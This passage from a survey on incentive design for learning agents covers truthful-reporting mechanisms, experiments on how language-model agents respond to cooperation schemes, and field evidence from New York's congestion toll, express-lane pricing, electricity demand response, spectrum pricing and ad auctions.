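Every day the factory also reports its actual cost. A second payment cancels the part of its gain that depends on the day's report and checks the reports against the original probabilities. The factory pays a penalty on day $l$ if the frequency of any reported cost is off by more than a margin of about

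$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln\left(2\,l^{1+c}\right)}{2l}},$$

where c is a small positive constant. The penalty grows faster than the number of days. With c = 0.1, a factory that announced high costs on half of all days may report them on 33% to 67% of the first 100 days. After 10,000 days, or 27 years, the margin has shrunk to 2.3 percentage points. An honest factory almost surely pays only finitely many penalties, while a factory whose reports keep straying outside the margin faces an unlimited average penalty. A further check looks for reports that are correlated with those of other factories.

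Satchidanandan and Dahleh prove that honesty gives an agent the best long-run average payoff whatever the others do, as long as no other agent bankrupts itself. Honesty need not be best every day, because the guarantee allows lies on a share of days that shrinks to zero. A factory that discounts the future might still lie early, while the margins are wide. The costs must also be independent across factories. If a heat wave raised them all at once, honest reports could fail the correlation check.

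This mechanism handles an agent that looks far ahead and lies about its costs, but its theorem covers only one agent deviating at a time. With a single item for sale, the VCG payment is the second-price rule. Under that rule, honesty in the original game does little to protect a designer once owners can pay each other.

### Shaping the choice of agents

A designer or the owners can try to influence which agents enter the game, instead of restraining agents after deployment. *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning* (Clifton and Riché, 2020) treats the choice of learning algorithm as a game between two owners. A learning equilibrium is a pair of algorithms such that neither owner could get a higher long-run payoff by submitting a different one.

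The algorithms work in blocks of rounds. In each block, an agent first learns a policy that maximises an agreed measure of welfare and then plays it. If its partner departed from the agreed algorithm during the previous block, the agent instead spends one block learning and playing a policy that keeps the partner's payoff low, then returns to cooperation. The partner never gains overall by deviating, because even its best reply to punishment earns less than cooperation.

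Clifton and Riché prove that when agents can verify whether each other's moves follow the agreed algorithm, following it is a learning equilibrium and play converges to a local maximum of welfare. The proof also requires that the agents estimate both policies quickly enough and that no early move has permanent consequences.

When agents see only each other's moves, they must infer whether the partner is cooperating. Clifton and Riché use a statistical test that compares how well the agreed algorithm and an unrestricted model explain the partner's moves. In simulations of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents using this test reached mutual cooperation, while one paired with an ordinary learner ended up in mutual defection. In a coin-collecting grid game, punishing an ordinary learner also left the punisher with very low payoffs. The tests needed a fair amount of tuning and have no comparable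 guarantee. Clifton and Riché also assume that the agents know each other's true rewards, so their method does not stop an owner from exaggerating its own rewards to tilt the agreed policy in its favour.

*Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2026) gives the task of steering agents to a designer, such as the platform on which they meet. In one example, two firms choose agents to negotiate a contract. Each can use an expensive model or a cheap one, and firm 2 can add a tool that looks up market prices to improve its bargaining position. At the only equilibrium, both firms use cheap models, firm 2 adds the tool, and welfare is 7.80. If the platform bans the tool, welfare rises to 8.47, the highest in the game. But firm 2's payoff falls from 3.90 to 3.85, so it has a reason to oppose the ban or get around it.

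Madmon and Tennenholtz also used recorded bargaining results for 13 language models to calculate which models two self-interested owners would choose. Restricting the choice to certain models from one provider raised welfare at equilibrium by 11%. The platform also had to exclude one weaker model from that provider, because allowing it created a second equilibrium with lower welfare than with no restriction. Recommending pairs of models, and giving vouchers to owners who followed the recommendation, raised welfare by 30%, or about 20% after subtracting the value of the vouchers.

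These figures are predictions from a table of average payoffs, not observations of how owners responded to the restrictions or vouchers. The calculation also treats each model as a fixed agent, but an owner who accepts a voucher for the recommended model can still change its instructions, so the platform would have to inspect those too.

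## What incentive schemes do to language-model agents

A language-model agent sends a written description of its situation to a large language model and carries out the action named in the reply. The model retains no information between calls, so in a repeated game each prompt has to include a record of the earlier rounds. The agent can learn from that record during the game. Its behaviour can also change between games, when a developer retrains the model or an owner switches to one that earns more. But the agent may hardly adapt at all, in which case a scheme designed for learners would have little effect.

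### Fixed habits in a repeated game

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested how five models respond to changing incentives. Six agents each start with 40 units and contribute 0, 2 or 4 of them to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p. The group does best if nobody contributes when p is below one half, and if the pool reaches exactly 120 when p is above one half, for example with each agent contributing 20 in total. For a designer, p resembles a penalty for failing to cooperate.

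The table shows how much each agent paid on average when the same model played all six parts. In the last three columns, the prompt added that only the agent's own final payoff mattered.

| | No risk | Average of 10% and 90% risk | Own payoff only, no risk | Own payoff only, 10% | Own payoff only, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best equal payment for the group | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
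| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With the original prompt, every model except Grok paid almost the same at low risk as at high risk. Extreme caution could explain paying 20 units to avoid even a 10% risk of losing everything, but it cannot explain paying when there is no risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna, once told to care about its own payoff, paid little at low risk and its full share at high risk. Human groups playing by the same rules reached the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

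The models answered direct questions better than they played. When asked in separate calls which of two plans would earn more, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly chose correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed. Their payments in the game still barely changed.

### How much regret the agents had

The same study placed one agent among five scripted partners, so the agent's regret can be calculated. If all five partners always pay 4, the pool reaches 120 without the agent. The best fixed action is then to pay nothing, and every unit the agent pays counts as regret. Over ten rounds, regret was 4.5 units for GPT-5.6 Luna, 10.9 for Gemini, 15.3 for Claude, 20.4 for Qwen and 32.9 for Grok. An agent that chose at random would average 20.

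Multiplicative weights guarantees a regret of at most about 13 units in a game of this length and scale. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini stay within this bound, and Claude slightly exceeds it. Qwen does no better than chance, and Grok does much worse. Ten rounds are too few to establish whether any of these agents is a no-regret learner.

Some of the agents learned something during the game. Claude and Gemini almost stopped paying once their payments could no longer affect the outcome, while Qwen paid another 8.1 units and Grok another 16.2. The prompt did not show the running total, so arithmetic errors may explain some of this waste. In the tests with fixed payments, the partners' behaviour explained 69% to 92% of the variation in what each model except Grok paid. The risk, alone or combined with the partners' behaviour, explained at most 5%, whereas it would explain half for an agent that always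 responded optimally. These models therefore react much more to their partners' behaviour than to the risk, which is the incentive a designer would adjust.

How the prompt records past rounds also affects how agents play. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025), identical agents repeatedly chose routes through a road network. Play was steadier and closer to equilibrium when the agents received a summary instead of the full transcript, and their regret instead of their raw payoffs. Giving them less information about the others' choices also helped. A platform that runs the game could use this to make agents learn better without paying them. But the experiment used a network that exhibits Braess's paradox, in which an extra road makes everyone's trip longer at equilibrium. Helping agents find the equilibrium on such a network can reduce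 welfare unless the designer also charges tolls or closes the extra road.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) makes a different theoretical argument, one that does not rely on low regret. It considers agents that update their beliefs about the other players' strategies and gradually learn to respond optimally. In an infinitely repeated game, such agents eventually play as they would in a Nash equilibrium. The paper argues that reasoning models can meet these conditions and tests Qwen 3.5-27B in five repeated games. Even if the argument is right, the folk theorem allows both good and bad equilibria in such games, so a designer would still have to help agents reach a good one.

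### Schemes that change the game

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared ways of making cooperation worthwhile for self-interested agents. They used four social dilemmas, in which agents do better together by cooperating but each is tempted not to:

- the Prisoner's Dilemma;
- a three-player public goods game, in which agents can benefit from a common fund without contributing;
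- a trust game, in which one player invests and the other decides whether to share the returns;
- the traveller's dilemma, in which two players name prices and each gains by slightly undercutting the other.

The six agents were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each was prompted to maximise its own points. Without an incentive scheme, all except GPT-4o defected almost every time.

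The schemes changed what the agents could do or earn. In the repetition scheme, the same agents had a 0.8 probability of meeting again after each round, so a game lasted five rounds on average. In the reputation scheme, agents changed partners every round but saw their new partner's recent history. In one version, they also saw the history of that partner's earlier partners.

The other two schemes kept the dilemma to a single round but held a vote first. Each agent proposed a mediator or a contract, and the agents played under the proposal with the most approval. A mediator here makes moves for agents that delegate to it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, it can cooperate if both agents delegate and defect if only one does, so neither agent risks being exploited.

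A contract makes agents pay each other depending on what they do. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents earn 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 3 and its partner 0. If a contract requires a lone defector to pay its partner 2, each agent earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. As with the promises of Monderer and Tennenholtz, neither agent pays anything when both cooperate.

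In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates, averaged over the four dilemmas.

| Scheme | All six agents equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own history | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Reputation, longer chain of histories | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
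| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, the fuller version of reputation, mediators and contracts can all sustain full cooperation in equilibrium. Universal defection remains an equilibrium too, so the theory does not predict which scheme will work best. The experiment suggests that agents do better when a scheme makes cooperation safe within a single round than when they have to build trust over several rounds.

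Reputation failed as an incentive. Agents cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history yet. They also cooperated more when another round was less likely, although a shorter future gives them less reason to protect their reputation. Under the repetition scheme, varying the chance of another round from 0.7 to 0.9 made little difference. These agents do not seem to weigh future rewards the way the folk theorem assumes.

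Contracts did well partly because one good proposal was enough for the whole group. In the public goods game, 94% of proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did. In the trust game, most models succeeded only 50% to 67% of the time. In a separate Stag Hunt test without a scheme, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to reach the better equilibrium. Every scheme except contracts solved this problem for GPT-4o and Qwen. A contract can apparently confuse a weaker model even in a game where cooperation is already an equilibrium.

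#### What happens when owners choose the successful models

Tewolde and colleagues calculated the last column of the table by starting with all six agents equally common and applying 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics to the measured payoffs, so that agents with higher payoffs became more common. This represents owners switching models, not individual agents learning. Selection removes the more cooperative agents when there is no scheme, but with repetition, mediators or contracts it removes those that fail to cooperate when cooperating is in their interest, and payoffs rise to almost the maximum.

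Selection worked less well in the game with the shared pool. Everyone at a table faces the same risk, so whoever pays less earns more than the others there. When the population was a single table of six, selection favoured Qwen, which tends to pay nothing in the last round. At 90% risk, groups then reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if the model was chosen at random. With 30 agents mixing across many tables, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk but still favoured Qwen at low risk.

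Mixing different models can also undo cooperation that looks reliable when a model plays with copies of itself. In these tests, six Gemini agents reached the target in every game. When Huynh and colleagues replaced one of them with Qwen, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games. A designer who has tested a scheme on one model at a time therefore knows little about how it will work on a platform where owners bring different models.

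### Schemes that exist only in the prompt

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,535 single-shot games based on a catalogue of AI risks. In one game, two defence ministers each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or build them faster. A model reads the story from one minister's point of view and recommends an action. A separate call gives the other side's choice, and neither side learns from the result.

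In tests of 15 models, the two choices maximised total payoffs in 61% of the games on average. Claude 4.5 Opus did best, at 87%, and Qwen3 30B did worst, at 33%. The researchers then added a short passage that described one of five schemes and named the action that would lead to a socially good outcome.

For eight models, the baseline was 0.59 for socially optimal choices and 0.57 for equilibrium play. The models include Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama 3.2 3B.

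| Scheme | What the added passage describes | Change in socially optimal choices | Change in equilibrium play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | The other side says it will take the good action | between +0.13 and +0.18 | +0.03 |
| Contract | The other side is legally bound to take it | +0.13 | +0.04 |
| Payment | The other side offers money for taking it | between +0.13 and +0.18 | −0.06 |
| Penalty | Both sides face a fine for not taking it | between +0.13 and +0.18 | −0.06 |
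| Mediator | A respected expert recommends it | +0.18 | −0.06 |

The size of these gains is uncertain because a revised summary of the work reports improvements of up to 31%, though the mediator ranks first in both accounts. The effect also varies by model, from 0.01 for Llama 3.2 3B to 0.30 for Grok 4.1.

These results provide little evidence about incentives. The passages on payments and penalties give no amounts, and Cobben and colleagues score the choices by the original payoffs. The decline in equilibrium play is therefore not necessarily a mistake, because an agent that expects a large payment for cooperating may be playing an equilibrium of the game described in the new prompt.

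The mediator's passage changes no payoffs. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, it recommends cooperation, which a self-interested agent should refuse. Models that follow it may simply be taking advice from an authority in the prompt. People in Duffy and Feltovich's experiment complied less when a recommendation was not worth following. To separate the scheme's effect from the suggestion's, one could add a passage that recommends the same action without mentioning an expert, contract or payment.

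How a prompt presents the game can matter more than any of these schemes. When Cobben and colleagues replaced the Prisoner's Dilemma stories with bare payoff tables, the share of socially optimal choices fell from about 50% to 3% across 14 models. Claude 4.5 Opus switched from nearly always cooperating to nearly always defecting. This helps explain why the agents in *CoopEval*, which saw explicit payoffs and were told to maximise their own points, defected so consistently. Designers therefore need to test agents with the kind of prompt their owners will use.

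### Sensitivity to payoff size and language

Multiplying all of a game's payoffs by the same positive number does not change its best responses or equilibria. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested whether it changes the behaviour of language-model agents. Pairs of identical agents played 10,000 Prisoner's Dilemmas of ten rounds each. The stakes ranged from 0.01 to 1,000 times the baseline, and the prompts were in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese or Arabic. The models were the same as in the shared-pool game, except that GPT-5.4 Nano replaced GPT-5.6 Luna.

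Cooperation changed substantially with the size of the numbers in the payoff table, often in opposite directions for different models. The effect also depended on the language of the prompt. When no number exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more after being told they were selfish than after being told they were cooperative. With larger numbers, Claude and Gemini did the opposite. The Chinese and Arabic prompts listed penalties but told agents to maximise a reward, so differences involving those two languages may partly reflect this contradiction.

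Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large at three payoff scales in English and Vietnamese, and found that the models' behaviour changed with the stakes and the language. Newer models still have this problem.

A learning agent can be somewhat sensitive to the scale of payoffs. If it uses multiplicative weights with a fixed step size, it learns faster when payoffs are larger, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma it still moves towards defection. It is harder to explain through learning why a change in scale moves different models in opposite directions. Han and colleagues also found that an agent's next move generally depended more on its own last move than on its partner's, which again suggests habit.

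A payment that works in cents may therefore fail in dollars. The problem is worst for schemes that promise very large sums, such as the growing cap for game trees, because the number itself may change how agents behave. Payment tests that infer preferences from behaviour have a similar weakness, since their results may hold only for the units and language the designer used.

### Which theoretical results could carry over

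Results that require agents only to avoid dominated actions have the best chance of holding for language-model agents. The agents in *CoopEval* mostly met this condition when they saw explicit payoffs and were clearly told to maximise their own points. A designer could therefore try the promise described earlier to compensate any agent that hunts stag alone. GPT-5.2 would be a useful test case, since it often misses the better equilibrium without help. But not every model meets the condition. Grok 4.20 kept contributing to the pool when the risk was zero, even when told that only its own payoff mattered.

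Guarantees based on vanishing regret do not yet have this support. For two agents with regret of √T, the theorem on vanishing payments applies only from 64 rounds onwards, but the repeated games described above last about five or ten. A proper test would need hundreds of rounds and a compact record of the history. It would also need to measure whether regret per round keeps falling against opponents who change their behaviour.

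The payment tests of Yorulmaz and Başar require agents to start afresh under each new label, which is difficult for people but easy for language-model agents. A new conversation gives the agent a fresh start, unless its owner has added a memory that carries over. The agent must still have low regret within each conversation, which remains unproven.

Adaptive tolls depend on agents responding to the charge. If agents pay 20 units whether the risk is 10% or 90%, a designer who adjusts a charge in small steps may see no change in behaviour and so not learn whether to raise or lower it. It would be safer to try very different charges first and proceed only if the agents react. The experiments also leave out the strongest public models of late 2026, so a designer should repeat these checks whenever owners switch to a new model.

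Replicator dynamics may describe the owners of language-model agents better than the agents themselves. Even if each model's behavior is fixed, a population can adapt when owners replace models that perform poorly. Repetition, mediators and contracts all did well under this kind of selection, which makes them promising for platforms where owners compare results and switch models freely. The population adapts only as quickly as owners notice that another model earns more, and the evidence for this process so far is calculated from recorded games.

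## Use in traffic, electricity, radio spectrum, auctions and shared resources

Drivers, households and advertisers have long adapted to prices that others set. Few of the designers in these markets used steering theory, but their schemes test some of its assumptions on real people and firms.

| Setting | Agents | What they learn from | What the designer sees | What the designer controls | Kind of evidence |
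|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Drivers, taxi companies | Travel times and tolls | Vehicle counts, speeds | Tolls | Deployments |
| Electricity | Households, factories | Bills, notices, displays | Meter readings | Prices and rebates | Field trials |
| Radio spectrum | Communication firms | Data rates and costs | Transmission power | A congestion price | Simulation |
| Search advertising | Advertisers, bidding software | Clicks and spending | Bids | Minimum prices, ranking rules | Market data, a field experiment |
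| Shared funds | People in online games | Their own payouts | Contributions | How to divide the fund | Experiments with people |

### Charging drivers to enter Manhattan

Since 5 January 2025, New York has charged vehicles that enter Manhattan south of 60th Street, except on two highways along the edges. A car with an electronic tag pays $9 at peak times and $2.25 overnight, according to SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026). Taxis and ride-hailing cars can instead pay a smaller charge per trip, which they collect from the passenger. The peak price will rise to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031, according to 6sqft's *One year of congestion pricing in NYC, 27 million fewer vehicles*. The toll therefore depends on the time and date, but not on how many vehicles enter.

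The figures below come from the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the toll and much of the region's public transport. The 2025 figures are from its press release *ICYMI* (2026) and its *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026). The 2026 figure is from the papers for its *Bridges & Tunnels Committee Meeting* (2026).

| Measure | Period | Compared with | Change |
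|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles entering | 2025 | Estimate without the toll | −11% |
| Distance driven in the zone | January to September 2025 | Before the toll | −7.1% |
| Speed in the zone and on the exempt highways | January to October 2025 | A year earlier | +4.6% |
| Morning speed on bridges and tunnels into the zone | January to October 2025 | A year earlier | +23% |
| Bus speed in the zone | January to September 2025 | A year earlier | +2.3% |
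| Vehicles entering the zone | January to June 2026 | A year earlier | −1.0% |

The 11% fall in traffic, about 73,000 vehicles a day, is measured against an estimate of how many vehicles would have come without a toll. According to a presentation from the US Transportation Research Board, the MTA based this estimate on October 2023 traffic, adjusted for the season, and stopped maintaining it after the first year. The official figures for 2026 therefore compare traffic in the tolled zone only with earlier traffic in the same zone.

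Even those comparisons need care, because the reported figures differ. Zone entries fell 3.5% in the year to May, according to the minutes of the MTA committee's June meeting. In the next month's report, the fall for the year to June was 1.0% for the zone alone and 3.5% for the zone and the exempt highways together.

Traffic may have fallen further at an unchanged price because drivers were still learning, for example by discovering a train that suits them, but there are other possible explanations. Traffic also fell by 1.9% on the MTA's nine tolled bridges and tunnels, most of which do not lead into the zone. Snowstorms kept drivers at home in January and February, and the MTA noted in its report on May that gas prices had risen by nearly 19%.

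Traffic may not speed up even when fewer vehicles enter the zone. SparkyData compares several measures of speed in central Manhattan. The city's indicator, based on yellow taxis, fell to 6.5 miles per hour, the lowest in its open records. State figures show that vehicle speeds were 4% higher in 2025. A working paper based on Google Maps estimates that traffic in the zone was about 11% faster than it would have been without the toll. These results can all be true because the measures cover different vehicles and hours, and only the last estimates what would have happened without the toll. A designer who set the toll by the externality rule would need to know how much delay each extra vehicle causes, and these measures could lead to quite different answers.

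The toll also depends only loosely on the delay a driver causes. A car that parks as soon as it arrives pays the same as one that circles for six hours. On weekdays from March to mid-September 2026, SparkyData found that 7% fewer cars, pickups and vans entered than a year earlier, but 2% more taxis and ride-hailing cars. Taxis and ride-hailing cars make up over a third of weekday entries and may keep driving around the zone all day.

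New York's toll is good evidence that drivers respond to a charge, but not that an adaptive toll would settle at the right level, because the price went from zero to 9 dollars and has not changed since. A designer can compare traffic at those two prices but can't tell whether 10 dollars would be better than 9. The increase in 2028 will add one more price to compare, three years after the last change.

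### A toll that responds to traffic

On two freeway corridors around Minneapolis and St Paul, people driving alone can pay to use an express lane that is free for buses and carpools. A computer resets the price every three minutes based on how dense traffic in the lane is. The designer thus adjusts the price far faster than most drivers can learn, whereas in the two-timescale update the designer adjusts more slowly than the agents learn.

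*HOT or Not* (Janson and Levinson, 2014) reports three field experiments that changed the prices of high-occupancy toll (HOT) lanes to test how drivers responded. More drivers chose the lanes when the toll was higher. The elasticity was positive but below 1, so a 10% higher toll was associated with an increase in use of less than 10%. Drivers paid roughly 60 to 120 dollars per hour of travel time saved, much more than the usual estimates of what an hour is worth to them.

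One likely reason is that drivers see the price before they choose a lane and take a high price as a warning of congestion ahead. The toll then acts partly as a recommendation. This matters because the convergence proof for the social-gradient rule described earlier requires higher charges to reduce the actions they apply to. If a higher price attracts more drivers, raising it to clear the lane makes the lane more crowded. A designer could try to separate the two effects by displaying each lane's expected travel time next to the price, so that drivers don't have to guess it from the toll.

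### Paying electricity users to cut demand

Electricity supply must match demand at every moment, and the last power plants to start up on a hot afternoon are usually the most expensive. In demand response, a utility or grid operator pays users to use less electricity at such times or shift their use to other hours. As the designer, it can read users' meters but cannot see how much discomfort or lost production a reduction causes.

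Wolak (2006), in *Residential Customer Response to Real-Time Pricing*, analysed an experiment with 123 households in Anaheim, California. On days when power was scarce, the utility paid some of them 35 cents for each kilowatt-hour their peak use fell below a reference level. On those days, these households used 12% less electricity in peak hours than a control group.

The reference level is the weak point of such schemes, because nobody can observe what a household would have used without the payment. Suppose the utility sets it at the household's average consumption over the previous ten ordinary days, and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A household that wastes one kilowatt-hour on each of those days spends 1 dollar and raises its reference level by one kilowatt-hour. It then collects an extra 35 cents on each scarce day to which that level applies, so it profits if there are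 three or more such days.

Large users have done something similar. In 2013, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission penalised Lincoln Paper and Tissue, a mill in Maine that normally generated some of its own power. The commission found that the mill had run its generator less and bought more from the grid while the operator was measuring its reference level. The mill then collected payments for reductions it achieved by running the generator as usual.

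Users also need to see the effects of their actions. Jessoe and Rapson (2014), in *Knowledge Is (Less) Power*, studied temporary price increases among 437 households in Connecticut. Households that faced only the higher prices cut their electricity use by 0% to 7%, while those that also had a real-time display of their consumption cut it by 8% to 22%. The no-regret procedures in earlier sections use the payoff that every action would have earned in each round, whereas a household without a display may see only one total a month. Vasileiou and colleagues, who propose using their adaptive incentives for energy pricing, assume that every user immediately chooses the best response to a new price. The trial suggests this assumption is much less realistic for households without good feedback.

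#### Why a payment per unit is not enough

Suppose a grid operator expects to be one unit of electricity short tomorrow. It can book a generator today for 80 or buy power at the last minute for 150. A factory could instead cut its use by one unit, but it does not yet know whether this will cost it 20, on a good day, or 200, on a bad day. On a bad day, the operator would buy the last-minute power because it costs less than the cut.

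If 80% of days are good, relying on the factory costs 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 150 = 46 on average, so the operator should not book the generator. If only half are good, relying on the factory costs 85, and booking the generator is cheaper. But if the operator offers 100 for each unit cut, the factory will sign up in either case, because it earns 80 on good days and loses nothing on bad ones. The operator therefore can't tell from the factory's decision whether to book the generator.

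Satchidanandan and Dahleh conclude that payments proportional to the reduction in demand, which earlier trials used, cannot maximize welfare. They recommend that day-ahead markets accept bids that state probabilities, and their earlier mechanism gives factories an incentive to report these probabilities honestly. The evidence for that mechanism is a proof, whereas trials have shown that the simpler payments reduce demand.

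### A congestion price for radio spectrum

Firms that transmit on the same frequencies interfere with each other. A firm that raises its power improves its own signal but forces others to accept slower connections or raise their power too. Snow and Krishnamurthy simulate a regulator who sees how much power the firms use but does not know what faster connections are worth to them. Firm $i$ chooses power $a_i$ and earns

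$$v_i \log\!\Big(1+\frac{a_i}{\sigma^2+\sum_{j\ne i}\alpha_{ji}a_j}\Big) \;-\; \Big(\phi^0+\phi^1\sum_j a_j\Big)a_i.$$

The first term is the value of firm $i$'s data rate, where $v_i$ is how much the firm values speed, $\sigma^2$ is background noise and $\alpha_{ji}$ is the share of firm $j$'s power that reaches firm $i$ as interference. The second term is the congestion price. The regulator sets $\phi^0$, a basic price per unit of power, and $\phi^1$, which makes every unit more expensive as total power rises.

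For example, suppose four firms each transmit at power 1 and have a $v_i$ of 0.8. Background noise is 1, and 15% of each firm's power reaches every other firm. Before any charge, a small increase in one firm's power raises that firm's payoff by about 0.33 per unit and lowers the other three firms' combined payoff by about 0.10 per unit. The regulator cannot calculate this externality from the firms' power alone, because it also depends on how much the firms value speed.

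In the simulation, four firms chose among 25 power levels using the logit formula. The regulator adjusted both parts of the price over 1,000 steps, using ten different limits on power at each step, to reduce the Pareto gap, which measures how far play is from looking socially optimal. The gap fell steadily, and the firms' total payoff rose.

This is encouraging because a smaller gap does not always mean higher welfare, as the Prisoner's Dilemma showed. But the simulation's total payoff includes only what the firms keep after paying the congestion price, not the regulator's revenue. A lower price therefore raises the total even if no firm changes its power, so the result does not show how much of the gain came from less interference.

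The number of observations needed is an obstacle here too. Two trial prices and ten limits per step make 20,000 games in all. Automatic radios could play these in a few hours if their behaviour settled within a second in each game.

### Do advertisers behave like no-regret learners?

When somebody runs a search, the search engine auctions the advertising positions on the results page. It typically ranks advertisers by their bids and by how likely people are to click on their ads. Each advertiser then pays, per click, about the lowest bid that would have kept its position. The search engine sees every bid but not what a click is worth to the advertiser.

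Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, showed how a platform can estimate what a click is worth to an advertiser by assuming that advertisers have low regret, without assuming that they have reached an equilibrium. For example, suppose an advertiser's bids brought it 100 clicks for 50 dollars. A higher fixed bid would have brought 120 clicks for 80 dollars, and a lower one 60 clicks for 20 dollars. If the advertiser has no regret, the 20 extra clicks from the higher bid were worth at most 30 dollars, or 1.50 dollars each. The 40 clicks it would have lost with the lower bid were worth at least 30 dollars, or 75 cents each.

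If the advertiser's regret might be as high as 10 dollars, the range widens to between 50 cents and 2 dollars. Anyone using the method therefore needs some idea of how well advertisers learn. Nekipelov and colleagues applied it to data from Microsoft's search auctions, but they assumed low regret and could not prove it from the data.

*Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning* (Noti and Syrgkanis, 2021) tested the assumption by using it to predict bids on the same company's platform. Models of no-regret learners predicted about as well as standard machine-learning methods when market conditions stayed similar, and significantly better when conditions changed between the training and test periods. They also predicted better than models in which advertisers always choose the best response to the current competition.

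This is some of the most direct field evidence for the no-regret assumption, and it covers the case designers care about, where conditions change and agents have to adapt. It does not establish that every advertiser's regret vanishes, which the steering guarantees require. The predictions also improved when Noti and Syrgkanis allowed for advertisers who value having their ads seen as well as clicked. A platform that counts only clicks may therefore mistake an advertiser's deliberate choice for poor learning.

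Platforms can adjust how they rank ads, the auction format and the reserve price, which is the lowest price they will accept. *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions* (Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2011) reports a large field experiment at Yahoo in which new reserve prices guided by auction theory substantially increased revenue.

A reserve price also limits what bidders can gain by colluding. In the earlier second-price auction with values of 1 and 0.5, the owners' payments to each other drove the seller's revenue towards zero. With a reserve price of 0.5, the first bidder would have to pay at least 0.5 to win, which is what the seller earned before the collusion. But if the only bidder on another day values the item at 0.4, it goes unsold and welfare falls by 0.4. Platforms usually tune these rules for revenue, so evidence that the rules achieve this does not show that they raise welfare.

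### Letting a learned policy divide a common fund

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) tested a learned policy on people. Groups of four played an online investment game like the one Balaguer and colleagues used with simulated participants. In every round, the fund grew before the designer divided it among the players.

Different ways of dividing the fund suit different players. Suppose one player receives 10 coins and the others receive 2 each. The rich player contributes 1 coin, the others contribute everything they have, and the fund grows by 60% to 11.2 coins. The table shows what each player has at the end of the round, including the coins they kept.

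| Rule for dividing the fund | Rich player | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 11.8 | 2.8 |
| In proportion to the amount contributed | 10.6 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the share of their own money contributed | 9.4 | 3.6 |

Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate how people had played and voted, then trained a policy to win the votes of these simulated players. When real players experienced both the learned policy and a rule designed by humans, a majority voted for the learned policy. The learned policy made up for some of the initial inequality and gave little to players who contributed only a small share of what they had.

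A popular policy does not necessarily produce the most welfare. In a later study, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem* (2025), Koster, Pîslar and colleagues trained a policy to maximise the players' total return rather than its popularity. The policy handed out money from a shared pool, and players decided how much to give back, which determined how much would be available later. The learned policy produced a larger surplus than the comparison rules and shared it more equally. It was more generous when the pool was full, and it temporarily gave less to players who had kept too much.

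The researchers then studied the policy and wrote a simpler rule that behaved similarly and that they could explain to the players. Players liked this version better. This suggests a practical way to use trained designers, in which the computer finds a good policy and people turn it into a rule they can understand and check.

These experiments are stronger evidence than simulations alone, because the policies had to work on people who were not in the training data. But the games were short and the stakes were small. Players who faced the same policy every day for a year would have far more chances to find its weaknesses.

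### Budgets, fairness and the law

In most of the models, the designer cares about welfare and treats payments as a cost or a transfer, but New York also needs the revenue from its congestion toll. According to TTNews' *Federal Judge Backs MTA in New York Congestion Toll Case*, the toll brought in $562 million in 2025 and is expected to finance $15 billion of public transport improvements. In the first half of 2026, the MTA collected $364.6 million from the toll and spent $55.7 million, about 15% of that revenue, on running it. If the toll fell whenever traffic cleared, the MTA would find it harder to promise money to projects that take years to build.

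Who gains also depends on how the revenue is used. In the earlier two-road example, an equal refund to every driver made both groups better off. New York instead spends the money on public transport, which helps people who can take a train more than those who have to drive. To address concerns about pollution in poorer neighbourhoods, the MTA and its partners committed $125 million to measures such as introducing cleaner trucks and replacing up to 1,000 refrigeration units at a food market in the Bronx.

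Two suburban counties sued over New York City's congestion toll, claiming that it was discriminatory and restricted drivers' right to travel. A federal appeals court rejected those claims in July 2026, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Rejects Bid To End NYC's Congestion Pricing*. Even a lawful charge can seem unfair to the people who pay it, and the models do not include the resulting political pressure.

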